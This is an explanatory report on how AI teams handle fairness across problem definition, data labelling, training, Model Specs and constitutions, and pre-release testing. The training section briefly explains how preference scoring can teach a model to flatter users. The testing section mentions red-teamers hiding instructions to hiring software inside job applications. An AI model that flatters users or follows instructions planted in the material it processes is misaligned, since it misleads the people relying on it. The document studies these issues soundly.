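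Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, however, so the team did not have enough data and turned to credit scores instead. CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and these were ranges because US law did not let it obtain exact scores without each person's consent. The ranges overlapped because suppliers defined them differently. The business analysts pointed out that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get approval. The task became predicting whether a person's score was above 500, and with this single cutoff the data scientist could ignore most of the overlaps.

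The team made these changes to get around problems with the data, but the changes also affected whose details would reach a dealer. Under the first plan, CarCorp would have sent most people to the dealer most likely to accept them. Under the second, people with a predicted score below 500 might never have reached a dealer. Suppose 1,000 people score below 500 and some dealer would have financed 80 of them. If CarCorp withheld the details of everyone in this group, those 80 would lose the chance of a loan they had under the first plan, even if the model predicted every score correctly.

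The first plan is not clearly fairer, though. A model trained on dealers' past decisions would repeat any prejudice in them, whereas a cutoff might lead dealers to consider people they used to turn away. Passi and Barocas leave open which concern is more serious. They report that the team did not explicitly debate the ethics of its system, and that its choice depended much more on the available data, the cost of buying more and business needs.

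Nobody lost a loan because of it, since the model did little better than a coin toss for people with scores near 500 and the company halted the project. This is also only one project. Passi and Barocas chose it because the work of defining the problem was especially visible in it, though they saw similar dynamics in the company's other projects. Still, a team member could have truthfully answered in a survey that ethics never came up, even though the team had settled a question of fairness.

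A poor choice of target can be hard to detect later. Passi and Barocas give the example of police data, in which arrests stand in for crime. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same number of burglaries, but the police make arrests for half of them in the first and a quarter in the second. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate the first neighbourhood twice as dangerous. Testing won't reveal the error, because the test data also record arrests.

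Even the form of a model's prediction can affect who is selected. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes research on choosing taxpayers to audit. Models that predicted the amount of misreported tax selected a very different mix of people from models that predicted only whether the amount exceeded a limit. Suppose one taxpayer has an 80% chance of having underreported by $2,000 and another has a 10% chance of having underreported by $100,000. If the limit is $1,000, the yes-or-no model ranks the first taxpayer higher, but a model that predicts the amount ranks the second higher, because the expected amounts are $1,600 and $10,000. If small errors are more common among people on low incomes, the yes-or-no model will select more of them for audit.

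### Writing fairness into the requirements

Once a team knows what it wants to predict, it has to write down how well the system must work and for whom. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) gives an example of a vague requirement, that a loan system must treat applicants fairly regardless of their financial background. A developer would not know how to test this, and a lender has to consider applicants' finances.

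A testable version needs a definition of fairness, and the common definitions can conflict. Demographic parity requires the system to approve the same share of each group. Equalised odds requires it to approve the same share $t$ of the people who would repay, and the same share $f$ of the people who would not, in every group. If a fraction $r$ of a group would repay, the share of the whole group that the system approves is

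$$rt + (1-r)f = f + r(t-f).$$

When two groups have the same $t$ and $f$ but different values of $r$, their approval rates can be equal only if $t = f$. The system would then approve people who would repay and people who would not at the same rate, which makes it useless to a lender. When repayment rates differ, the team therefore has to choose one definition or accept some departure from both, and engineers cannot test for fairness until someone has made that choice.

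Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners, whose projects covered 23 countries, about how fairness requirements arise. Ten described starting from the data, by which point a team has usually decided what to predict. For example, they noticed that the data underrepresented a group, then wrote a requirement or corrected the imbalance. Only two described working out what fairness should mean with experts or other departments, although ten said they gathered requirements from supervisors, clients or colleagues at some point.

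The participants also described how they record fairness requirements and what happens when fairness competes with other goals.

| Topic | Answer | People (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Shared platforms, such as Jira or Google Drive | 11 |
| | No official documentation | 10 |
| | Dedicated documents, such as model cards or ethics approvals | 4 |
| | Logs and company databases | 3 |
| Fairness against performance, usability and deadlines | Fairness plays no part in the decision | 16 |
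| | Fairness is negotiable | 6 |
| | Fairness is a core value | 4 |
| Fairness against functional features | Features come first | 16 |
| | Fairness comes first or counts equally | 5 |
| | Nobody considers fairness | 3 |
| | It depends on the feature | 2 |
| Measures used to check fairness | Little or no fairness evaluation | 12 |
| | Ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy | 11 |
| | Explicit fairness measures | 3 |

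Two participants explained how the lack of a fairness requirement affects later decisions. A data science manager said that fairness would lose priority unless someone explicitly framed it as a product requirement. A software developer said there had been no trade-off between fairness and features, because the project had no fairness requirement. A team notices when it misses deadlines or features because they are in the project plan from the beginning, but without a fairness requirement it has no target to check its work against.

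A written requirement may not be enough either. Deng and colleagues describe studies of finance, human resources and healthcare in which organisations made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. They also report that user researchers and product managers who tried to plan fairness testing often underestimated the resources it would take.

The interview counts are only a rough guide to product teams. Twelve of the 26 participants had research or R&D job titles. Some worked on wireless communication or remote sensing, where it is less clear how a system could treat one group of people worse than another, so leaving fairness out may be reasonable. But the interviewers explained fairness to participants who did not understand the term, so the answers may overstate these people's awareness at work. One had said a model was fair if its accuracy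 was above 80%. The recruitment messages did not mention fairness, just as Baldwin and colleagues' did not mention ethics.

Requirements are especially hard to write for systems that generate text. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to define fair output when the range of possible outputs is large. A participant in Boufaied and colleagues' study asked a chatbot the same question in test cases for Christian and Muslim users, and considered the chatbot fair if the results were equal. This gives engineers something to test, but it covers only one difference between users and only the questions the tester thought of.

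### Turning requirements into a design

The design determines what information the model receives and how its output affects people. A lender that predicts who will have trouble repaying could refuse those people a loan, or it could have an employee review their applications. The same wrong prediction does more damage in the first design.

Some US lenders have formal procedures for choosing a model's inputs. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair lending law described a unit responsible for complying with it. Reviewers check whether each variable has a sensible connection to creditworthiness and whether it correlates closely with a protected characteristic such as race. A former regulator said institutions often sort variables into red, yellow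 and green lists. Models may not use red variables, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible connection to credit.

These lists control what goes into a model but not what it predicts. A reviewer could approve every variable in a model like CarCorp's without asking whether a score of 500 was a reasonable cutoff.

Other teams remove sensitive features. A participant in Boufaied and colleagues' study removed city and gender from the data and found that the model became fairer. But the remaining variables may carry much of the same information, as job titles often do for gender. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who tried to reduce bias by dropping sex from the data, and so overlooked well-established methods that use such information.

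Users could point out problems with a system's design, but Deng and colleagues find that companies typically involve them only after the team has finalised the core features, and often only through user researchers. By then, users can report what goes wrong but have little say in what the company builds.

### Listing harms before building

An early impact assessment is meant to raise these questions while the team can still easily act on the answers. The team describes what the system is for and how else people might use it. It lists everyone the system could affect, including people who never chose to use it, and considers how the system could hurt each of them, whether it fails or works as intended. It then judges how likely and how serious each harm is, and decides whether to change the design, add a safeguard or stop. For a system that brakes for pedestrians, the list would include the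 driver of the car behind and the people the camera films.

A team can list only the harms it thinks of. *Farsight* (2024) presents a tool meant to help with this, designed for people who build early prototypes of AI features by writing prompts for a language model. A simple version has an alert symbol and a sidebar that make users aware of possible harms. The full version adds components that let users take a more active part in working out harms, with help from AI.

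The researchers tested both versions with 42 people in various roles at one large American technology company. They studied how the tool affected people's ability to identify harms and how they went about it, and how useful it was compared with commonly used resources. These measures are sensible for a prototyping tool, but a better list of harms protects people only if the team acts on it, and a test during prototyping ends long before the product reaches anyone.

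Some evidence also comes from ordinary work. In a 2023 study that Deng and colleagues review, practitioners said Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, a set of guidelines for designers and product teams, had helped them see risks to customers that they had overlooked.

### Deciding not to build

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) investigated why organisations abandon AI systems. They drew up a list of possible reasons from academic papers, journalism and industry reports, then looked for those reasons in two sets of cases. The first set came from a public database of AI incidents, in which 91 of 2,109 entries described an abandoned system. Organisations dropped 77 of these systems after deployment, and ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary projects, because the database collects systems that caused public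 controversy.

The second set came from a survey of 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects. Organisations stopped four while working out the problem, two while collecting data, five while retraining or evaluating the model, and one at deployment. Ethical concerns contributed to only three of the 12 decisions, and in all three the practitioner also reported technical difficulties. Technical difficulties, such as poor performance or a lack of reliable labels, contributed to at least 11 decisions, and resource constraints, such as long timelines or high costs, contributed to six.

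One of the three projects with ethical concerns aimed to identify high-risk labour operations, apparently on fishing vessels. The practitioner cited discrimination, privacy and the loss of human control. The team also lacked a full record of which vessels had broken the rules. It could have substituted news reports or a list of illegal fishing vessels, much as CarCorp used credit scores, but the project stopped while the team was still working out what to predict. The practitioner thought the organisation might return to the idea if it had a close partnership with front-line organisations. Two other practitioners reported a lack of reliable labels, but their projects continued until the team was retraining or evaluating the model.

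Chappidi and Singh asked who took part in each decision, but report only that most participants described no specific process for deciding. One participant said the organisation needed a central AI strategy. Published responsible AI toolkits offer little help because they rarely present abandonment as an option.

The practitioners also described five systems that they thought their organisation should have abandoned but did not. These systems summarised political news, predicted software faults, helped manage security vulnerabilities, extracted details from leases and detected disease outbreaks. The practitioner on the lease project warned that the model might invent information, but the client preferred an AI solution. No practitioner listed ethical concerns as a reason to stop any of the five, so the cases don't show that managers overruled ethical objections. Some of the objections still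 concerned possible harm. For example, the practitioner who described the outbreak detector cited technical problems and a lack of resources, and a detector that works badly could delay the response to an outbreak.

The proportions are very uncertain because they are based on only 12 abandoned projects. The survey also reached universities, governments and non-profit organisations, so not all the projects came from companies. In three cases, one reason for abandoning the project was that it would be cheaper or easier to outsource the work or buy an existing tool. An organisation that does this may still use an AI system, but someone else will have decided what it predicts.

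### Whether teams now start earlier

Deng and colleagues contrast the CarCorp study with five more recent studies in which teams looked for bias while still defining the problem. These teams examined training data and sensitive attributes and anticipated effects on marginalised communities. Some teams therefore do this work early, but the review does not give a number.

Boufaied and colleagues' interviews are consistent with these findings. Eight of the 26 participants described imbalanced or badly labelled data as a fairness concern early in a project, but 16 put features before fairness. Teams may well be noticing problems sooner without giving them much more priority.

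What teams look for also matters. The early concerns in Boufaied and colleagues' interviews were all about data, such as errors in labels, groups with too few examples or regions with no images. Fixing these would not have settled whether CarCorp should predict dealers' decisions or credit scores. Anticipating effects on marginalised communities comes closer to answering that question, but only if the team is willing to change what it predicts.

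## Collecting data and training the model

Once a team has decided what its system should predict, it needs examples to train the model on. A company building software to mark school essays as pass or fail, for example, has to choose which schools the essays come from and have people mark them by hand to give the model answers to imitate. Engineers then clean the data, for instance by deleting essays that scanned badly. If handwritten essays scan badly and come mostly from schools with few computers, this step removes many of those schools' pupils from the data.

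Engineers choose a training objective, the quantity that training is meant to minimize, which determines how much each mistake counts. They also tune the model by training several versions with different settings and keeping the one with the highest score. If the score is an average over all pupils, a version that often fails a small group can easily get the highest score.

### How an average hides a small group

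Suppose the company has 1,000 marked essays, 900 by native English speakers and 100 by pupils who learned English later. Training can produce any of three models.

| Model | Wrong results for 900 native speakers | Wrong results for 100 later learners | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 (4%) | 30 (30%) | 93.4% |
| B | 63 (7%) | 12 (12%) | 92.5% |
| C | 117 (13%) | 8 (8%) | 87.5% |

An objective that counts every error equally selects model A, which makes 66 errors in total, compared with 75 for B and 125 for C. Model A's overall accuracy hides its 30% error rate for later learners, just as the average miss rate hid the miss rate for children in the pedestrian example.

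The team can change the objective so that an error on a later learner's essay counts $w$ times as much as any other error. The total costs are then

$$L_A = 36 + 30w, \qquad L_B = 63 + 12w, \qquad L_C = 117 + 8w.$$

Model B has the lowest loss once $w$ is above 1.5, and model C once $w$ is above 13.5. With a weight of 2, training selects B, which lowers the error rate for later learners from 30% to 12% and overall accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Reweighting the data by including every later learner's essay twice has the same effect, because the sums are the same. With a weight of 20, training selects C, which is worse for native speakers than for later learners and makes 50 more errors than B.

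Choosing B over A means accepting 27 more errors for native speakers in return for 18 fewer for later learners. Someone has to decide whether that is fair, because arithmetic alone can't determine the right weight. The team might avoid the choice by collecting more essays from later learners. Unlike copies, these contain new information, and a model trained on them might do better than A for both groups.

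More data will not help if the labels are wrong, as when arrests stand in for crime. If the markers wrongly failed 20 of the 100 later learners, giving these essays more weight would only reinforce the markers' mistakes in the model. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* warns that a fix at the wrong step can hide the real problem or reduce accuracy unnecessarily.

Finding the right step is hard even for people with training. The same paper describes an exercise with 37 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. After a lecture on how each step can cause harm, they struggled to connect harms to plausible causes. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more comprehensive data, which the researchers considered correct but too vague to act on.

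Weighting also requires the team to know who belongs to which group, and the law may limit how the team uses that knowledge. In 2020 the American lender Upstart agreed to an outside investigation of racial discrimination in its lending model. The investigators rejected methods that use race to influence a model, apparently because of the legal risk. Instead, they trained models on different combinations of features and compared the results for Black and white applicants. They found a less discriminatory model that performed somewhat worse, but the search took so long that Upstart had updated its own model before they finished.

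### What teams said in 2019

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 major companies about how they dealt with fairness problems. They then surveyed a broader group of 267 practitioners. Many interviewees said their teams usually considered the training data, rather than the model, the most important place to improve fairness. Survey respondents gave similar answers.

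| Survey answer | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| The team has some control over collecting and curating data | 65% | All respondents |
| The team considers fairness when it does so | 58% | Those with some control |
| The team has tried to fix a fairness problem in its product | 21% | All respondents |
| It tried collecting more training data | 73% | Those who had tried to fix a problem |
| The team tries to reduce human bias in labelling or scoring at least sometimes | 69% | The 32% who got this question |

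The second row represents about 38% of all respondents, and the fourth represents roughly 41 people. More data was therefore the most common remedy, but only a minority of respondents had tried any.

Most interviewees had no process for collecting balanced data. A data scientist said of new data, "If it is available to us, we ingest it." An engineer on a team that built essay-scoring software said the model needed examples of high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the team's data. The engineer wanted a way to choose which schools to collect from without first paying people to score every essay.

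Collecting more data was also difficult. One image-captioning system recognised celebrities from some countries much better than those from others, but nobody on the team knew what the missing celebrities looked like. The team's developers estimated by intuition how many images they needed. Their estimates were often wrong, and it could take two weeks to find out. A developer on another captioning team called data collection a last resort because of its cost. An engineer working on gesture recognition doubted whether it was right to target people for data collection because of their personal characteristics, even for their own benefit.

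Some teams changed the product instead. One captioning system often labelled female doctors as nurses, and its developers traced the problem to imbalanced training data. They replaced both words with "healthcare professional", which stopped the insulting labels without any new images but made the captions less informative.

Holstein and colleagues recruited some interviewees from teams whose products had received bad publicity for unfairness, and acknowledge that their participants may have been unusually motivated. Other teams at the time may have done less. Even in this sample, 36% of survey respondents said their team did not prioritise fairness at all.

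### What has changed since then

Deng and colleagues describe a 2024 survey by Oldfield, which found that a larger share of practitioners considered fairness important in modelling work than in 2019, though the two surveys recruited people differently. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, 49% of developers reported using diverse training data. The increase from the 38% above may not show progress, because the questions differ and a team may want diverse data simply to make a model more accurate.

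In *A Catalog of Fairness-Aware Practices in Machine Learning Engineering*, Voria, Sellitto and colleagues (2025) extracted 414 possible fairness practices from 135 papers and condensed them into 28. Of the 414, 119 concerned data preparation, more than any other phase, and 65 concerned training and testing the model. These are researchers' proposals, and Voria and colleagues note that companies have been slow to adopt methods for reducing bias.

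The tools companies do use are less helpful at this stage. Deng and colleagues find that fairness toolkits mainly evaluate a model's predictions and offer little support for exploring data or choosing features. One study in their review found that practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each meant, then used the results to justify the model.

### Who labels the data

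Annotators label training examples, such as by drawing boxes around pedestrians or marking comments as abusive. Some do this as piecework on online platforms, where companies known as requesters post tasks. Others, often in poorer countries, are full-time employees of firms that sell annotation to AI companies. Both groups look at the examples more closely than almost anyone else, but they usually have no say in which labels are available.

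*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) reports on several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies. It found that categories chosen by people above the annotators strongly shaped how the annotators interpreted images. Suppose a carmaker's list contains only "pedestrian" and "cyclist". An annotator who sees someone pushing a bicycle has to choose one, and the carmaker may never learn that the choice was difficult.

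The way a company combines labels can also remove information. Suppose one annotator in five recognises a particular insult because it comes from a dialect they speak. If the company assigns each comment to three annotators at random and accepts the majority label, the chance that it labels the insult as abusive is

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 0.104,$$

or about 10%. The model then learns that the insult is harmless, and an engineer who sees only the final labels cannot tell that anyone disagreed.

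Annotators could report such problems, but they have little reason or opportunity to. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes platform workers who assume that requesters know better, since requesters supply both the data and the categories. Some platforms let requesters keep work they have rejected, and the workers have no legal remedy. A worker who questions the instructions therefore risks losing pay. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), a study of annotators with full-time jobs, found that they rarely questioned the power managers and clients had over their interpretation of the data. Clients benefited from this strict hierarchy because they got data faster and it better met their own standards.

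Even when annotators object, their objections may not reach the product team. Deng and colleagues list tight deadlines, a lack of training in spotting unfairness and few channels for criticising the instructions as obstacles. The annotation firm or platform also stands between annotators and the product team. An annotator can tell a supervisor that a category makes no sense, but the supervisor's job is to deliver what the client ordered.

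There are some signs of improvement, though the evidence for a trend is thin. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners are increasingly aware that a diverse group of annotators makes data more representative. Some companies have written internal guidelines on fair pay and working conditions, and several teams have tried new pay structures, mental health support and better communication between engineers and annotators. However, the review cites the same two studies for these experiments as for the poor conditions of earlier years, so the studies cannot show that the experiments replaced those conditions.

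### Adapting a model that someone else trained

Many companies now start with a supplier's model and adapt it, often by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of their own examples. The essay company could fine-tune a general language model on its 1,000 marked essays. This would take far less data and computing power than training a model from scratch, but most of what the model learned would come from text the company has never seen.

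If this system fails people who learned English later in life, the company can no longer investigate the cause properly, because it cannot count, correct or reweight the supplier's data. It has to guess from the model's behaviour whether, for example, the data contains very little writing by such people, or a lot of it accompanied by comments that mock it. The first problem calls for more examples and the second for different ones.

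The company can still test the model on each group of pupils, add its own examples, send doubtful essays to a teacher or choose another supplier. It can also change what the system reports, as the captioning team did with doctors and nurses. These measures can reduce harm without revealing its source. If the supplier replaces the model, the company will have to repeat its tests.

Deng and colleagues note that the developers of general models may lack access to data about real users, which the companies that build on those models hold. Neither side then has all the information it needs, and they must also agree on who is responsible for a failure. Deng and colleagues found relatively little research on this arrangement, since most of the studies they reviewed concern older kinds of machine learning.

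### Written rules for language models

For the developers of large language models, training is the phase in which they teach the system how to treat people. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The developer then trains it on how to respond to requests. In one common method, people or another model compare two answers to the same request, and a separate scoring model learns a score $r$ for each answer so that

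$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Further training makes the model more likely to give answers with high scores. If an answer that flatters the user wins 70% of comparisons against one that corrects a mistake, its score will be higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and the model will learn to flatter. The instructions for making these comparisons are therefore ethical rules in practice, even if their writers only wanted better answers.

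Some developers now publish a document that describes how they want their models to behave. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec combines hard rules, which no user can override, with defaults that users and developers can change. The Spec also includes pairs of good and bad answers. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer provides the plan, and the bad one first requires the user to justify the business ethically. Many people would disagree with that choice, but they can see that OpenAI made it because the Spec is public.

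Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave, and states that its content directly shapes that behaviour. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), the company uses it to generate training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

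Anthropic and OpenAI disclose different things about who writes their models' rules. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) credit the January 2026 edition of Anthropic's constitution to five named people, several Claude models and "many other contributors", and they thank external reviewers without naming them. OpenAI instead describes a procedure. Any employee can propose a change, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and staff from several departments, including research, safety, legal and communications, give input. A "broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. OpenAI reports that consensus is often possible but does not explain who decides if they disagree.

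OpenAI discloses more about how it measures compliance. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. The tests use a small number of examples to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, and OpenAI publishes the results by section for successive models. It interprets them as a real and broad improvement, but concedes that a small part of the gain comes from judging older models by newer rules. The rules keep changing. For example, an August 2026 update recorded in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* clarified how models should interact with teenagers and respond to false premises.

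A test with few examples can miss a fairly common failure. If a model breaks a rule in 10% of relevant conversations, it has a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of passing a test of five independent examples. OpenAI also runs more targeted tests and says that its models do not yet fully follow the document. Training may not yet reflect a new rule, or may teach something that contradicts it. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

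Anthropic promises to be open about how Claude's behaviour differs from what the company intended, for example in system cards, its published reports on its models. The promise does not include a measure or a minimum level of compliance. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should disclose both how they make their models follow the documents that set out intended behaviour and how far the models do so. The second disclosure would be more useful to outsiders, because a company can follow a careful procedure and still produce a model that breaks its rules. For now, most public information about this work comes from the companies that do it.

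### Ethics, quality or performance

An engineer who gives later learners' essays more weight in training may record the change as a fairness improvement, a bug fix or a better result on a difficult part of the data. OpenAI writes that it treats training a model to contradict the Model Spec as "a serious bug", even though the rule might be about lying to users.

Holstein and colleagues' first interviews show how this can affect research. They asked product managers whether their teams had run into fairness problems. When managers said no, the interviewers asked whether such problems might exist undetected and whether anything unexpected had happened. Some managers then realised that they did have relevant experiences, which a questionnaire without these follow-up questions would have missed. The two "never" answers for training in the driving survey may hide similar cases.

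Surveys can also overcount fairness work. A team that collects varied data only to improve its model's average score might still report that it considers fairness. More specific questions would help with both overcounting and undercounting. For example, researchers could ask whether the team compared error rates between groups before it chose a model, and whether the comparison changed its choice.

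The name a team gives the work also affects whether it lasts. A technical manager told Holstein and colleagues that developers had a checklist for accuracy but nothing similar for fairness. Only 23% of the survey respondents who received the question (26% of the total) said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had fairness measures or targets. If the essay company tracks only overall accuracy, it will record the switch from model A to model B as a drop from 93.4% to 92.5%, and the next engineer to tune the model may well switch back.

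## Testing and the decision to release

Once engineers have finished a model, other people can try it, count its failures and argue about whether to release it. A company that has built software to read job applications and recommend people for interview, for example, would typically go through the steps below before release, though many companies merge or skip some of them.

| Step | Who usually acts | What they receive | How the step can fail |
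|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing harms and groups | Data scientists, product managers, any ethics specialists | Requirements, company policies, past complaints | Nobody thinks of a group, or the company has no data about it |
| Setting thresholds | Product managers, legal staff, senior managers | Results for earlier versions, business targets | The team accepts a default number without asking what it means |
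| Fairness tests | Data scientists, sometimes testers | The model and a test dataset | The test data have the same faults as the training data |
| Adversarial tests | Staff who try to make the system fail, sometimes outsiders | A working version of the system | The testers have similar backgrounds and overlook the same things |
| Recording results | Whoever ran the tests | Scores and examples of failures | The engineers change the model and nobody updates the record |
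| Release review | Legal, privacy, security or ethics staff | A summary or questionnaire from the product team | The summary leaves out the worst result |
| Decision to release, delay or cancel | A senior manager, or the product team itself | The reviewers' advice and the launch date | The launch date outweighs the advice |

### Why ethics work collects around testing

Testing lets people measure the problems they are concerned about. If an engineer predicts during design that hiring software will overlook women, a busy manager can disagree. Once the software is being tested, the engineer can show the manager 50 strong applications from women that it rejected. The team also has to reach a conclusion by the launch date, and usually a particular person must approve the release and would have to explain a public failure.

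This explanation is an inference, but it fits what practitioners report. Five of the nine people in the driving survey said ethics came up most of the time or always during testing. Evaluating a model's results was the most common method among the developers Baldwin and colleagues studied. Smith (2025) interviewed 21 university and company experts on fairness in machine learning for *Measuring the Immeasurable*. Several said that simple measures helped them win the support of senior managers, who have little patience for technical detail.

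The deadline also limits what a team can find out. One expert wanted feedback from users but could not try a model on 4,000 people from every country in the two weeks before it had to ship. User studies at this stage were often very small.

### Choosing groups and thresholds

Another of Smith's experts had a standard list of 12 to 15 characteristics, and would have liked to test every feature for all of them. Suppose there are 15, and each divides people into two groups. That makes 30 groups. Combining two characteristics at a time, as in "older women", gives 105 pairs with four groups each, or 420 more. The team needs enough examples of every group it tests, and more comparisons also produce more false alarms. If the software treated everyone equally and the team ran 15 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

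$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54.$$

Teams therefore pick a few groups. Some of Smith's experts started with harms they already knew about, and others with complaints on social media or to customer service. Complaints are good evidence that a problem matters to users, but they come only after someone has been harmed.

Companies often don't know their users' race, sex or disability status, so one expert settled for the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across a whole platform. On a music service, it is 0 if every musician gets equal exposure and close to 1 if a single musician gets nearly all of it. The coefficient would be the same whether the musicians with the least exposure were a random mix or all women.

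The team then has to decide how large a difference is acceptable, and some fairness toolkits supply a threshold based on the four-fifths rule. American regulators have long used this rule as a rough warning sign of discrimination in hiring, looking more closely if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise popular toolkits for coding the rule without its legal nuances.

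The rule could mislead a team. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for jobs, and half of each group are well qualified. The software recommends 80 men, 70 of them well qualified, and 64 women, 35 of them well qualified. The selection rates are 40% and 32%, so the ratio is exactly 0.8 and the software passes. But a well-qualified man has a 70% chance of being recommended, while a well-qualified woman has only a 35% chance. The rule is also unreliable for small groups. If the software recommends five of ten men and three of ten women, it fails with a ratio of 0.6, although chance could easily produce that difference.

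Three of Smith's experts described doing without a fairness threshold. They made the system as fair as they could without letting its performance fall too far. If $F(m)$ is the fairness of version $m$, $P(m)$ its performance, $P_0$ the current performance and $\delta$ the largest fall the company will accept, the team chooses

$$\max_m F(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(m) \ge P_0 - \delta.$$

Suppose a company's current hiring software has a gap of 12 percentage points between men and women. A second version narrows the gap to 9 points and lowers performance by 0.3%, and a third narrows it to 2 points and lowers performance by 1.5%. If the company accepts a performance drop of up to 0.5%, it releases the second version.

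This method can improve a product but can hardly ever stop one, because the current version always meets the condition and so the team always has something to release. If the company instead required a gap of at most 5 points, only the third version would qualify, and without it the team would have to delay. When the company chooses which quantity gets a fixed limit, before anyone runs a test, it largely determines whether the results can delay a release. Fairness evaluators may have no say in that choice, since several of Smith's experts said that managers set the definition of fairness or the criterion for success.

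### Looking for failures

In one common fairness test, an engineer changes a single characteristic and checks whether the result changes. For the hiring software, the engineer could replace a man's name with a woman's and leave the rest of the application alone. The two results should match, so the engineer doesn't need to know whether the applicant deserves an interview. But de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, warn that such changes can create unrealistic cases and false alarms. For example, a woman's name on an application that mentions ten years in a men's football team may confuse the software in a way that no real application would.

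Ordinary tests estimate how often a system fails on typical cases. If the software handles 300 randomly chosen applications without a serious error, the true error rate could still be about 1%, since software with that rate would pass the same test about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). A 1% rate would mean about 1,000 serious errors among 100,000 applicants.

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people deliberately search for cases that make the system fail. They might hide instructions to the software in a job application, or describe a career break in unusual words. Because testers choose cases they think will cause failures, the number they find is a poor guide to how often users will encounter one. The findings are more useful for identifying what to fix.

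Smith's experts mostly did this inside the company. One team kept test accounts with different countries, devices and interests. A tester could follow pages that a nurse in Bangladesh might follow and see what the system recommended. The expert who described the method knew it was no substitute for asking nurses in Bangladesh. Another expert's team interviewed engineers, product staff and marketers about possible risks, and a third expert recommended involving people with different backgrounds.

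Companies find it hard to involve outsiders in testing. According to Deng and colleagues, some practitioners now bring users into adversarial testing to find unusual cases that internal teams miss. But managers are often reluctant to show unfinished features to outsiders, and staff are unsure which approvals and safeguards they need. One of Smith's experts said that even with confidentiality agreements, asking users about an unreleased product could be too great a publicity risk. In two of the studies Deng and colleagues review, attempts to bring experts in a field such as medicine into model evaluation failed because schedules conflicted and there was too little money.

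### From improvised checks to procedures

The review by Deng and colleagues describes a shift from informal checks, some of which began in "water cooler conversations", to in-house procedures. Findings from individual studies in 2024 and 2025 are more mixed.

In June and July 2024, De Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed 22 people at a South American software company with 1,200 employees. The participants worked on four projects covering sign-language translation, models for the energy industry, language models in education, and facial recognition. The researchers began with testers but soon learned that data scientists, programmers and designers were also checking for bias, so they widened the study. They compared the interviews with test plans and other internal documents.

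De Souza Santos and colleagues found that most testing was still improvised. Data scientists usually led it, while professional testers helped define scenarios. One participant described changing shirts, positions and the appearance of hands in images to reduce bias, and adding people with different skin tones to see how the algorithm responded to each. These checks are sensible, but the teams had no common procedure for deciding which to run or when to stop. Several participants blamed a lack of time, and one said pressure for quick results had made it harder to analyse bias.

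Some of what participants described was general quality testing. They checked whether a model worked on new data and measured its overall accuracy. One participant pointed out that overall accuracy can hide poor results for a small group. The interviews lasted only 15 to 25 minutes. A language model picked out the relevant passages, and the researchers checked a random fifth of them against the transcripts. The study therefore gives a better idea of the range of methods than of how often participants used them.

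At about the same time, Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, surveyed 181 software practitioners about fairness toolkits, which are packages of ready-made measures and corrections. They examined how often people used a toolkit and which attitudes predicted that use. Habit was the best predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.543 (the test statistic printed beside it fits a value of about 0.45 better), compared with 0.161 for the intention to use a toolkit. So for some practitioners, fairness testing had become a routine. The survey can't show how many, because the researchers favoured people who already knew about the toolkits. The link with habit is also partly true by definition, since people who use something often are likely to call it a habit.

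Deng and colleagues summarise this research as finding that testing becomes habitual especially where companies support it, but in the survey itself, support from the organisation did not significantly predict use (coefficient 0.091, p = 0.091). Support may still matter, because if training helps people to form the habit, much of training's effect will not be visible in a model that already includes habit.

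The experts in *Pragmatic Fairness* (Smith, Burke and Fiesler, 2025) described the most established procedures, with standard lists of characteristics, test accounts and regular human review. They also described many shortcuts. *Pragmatic Fairness* calls this satisficing, or settling for a satisfactory result when time, data or support from managers is short.

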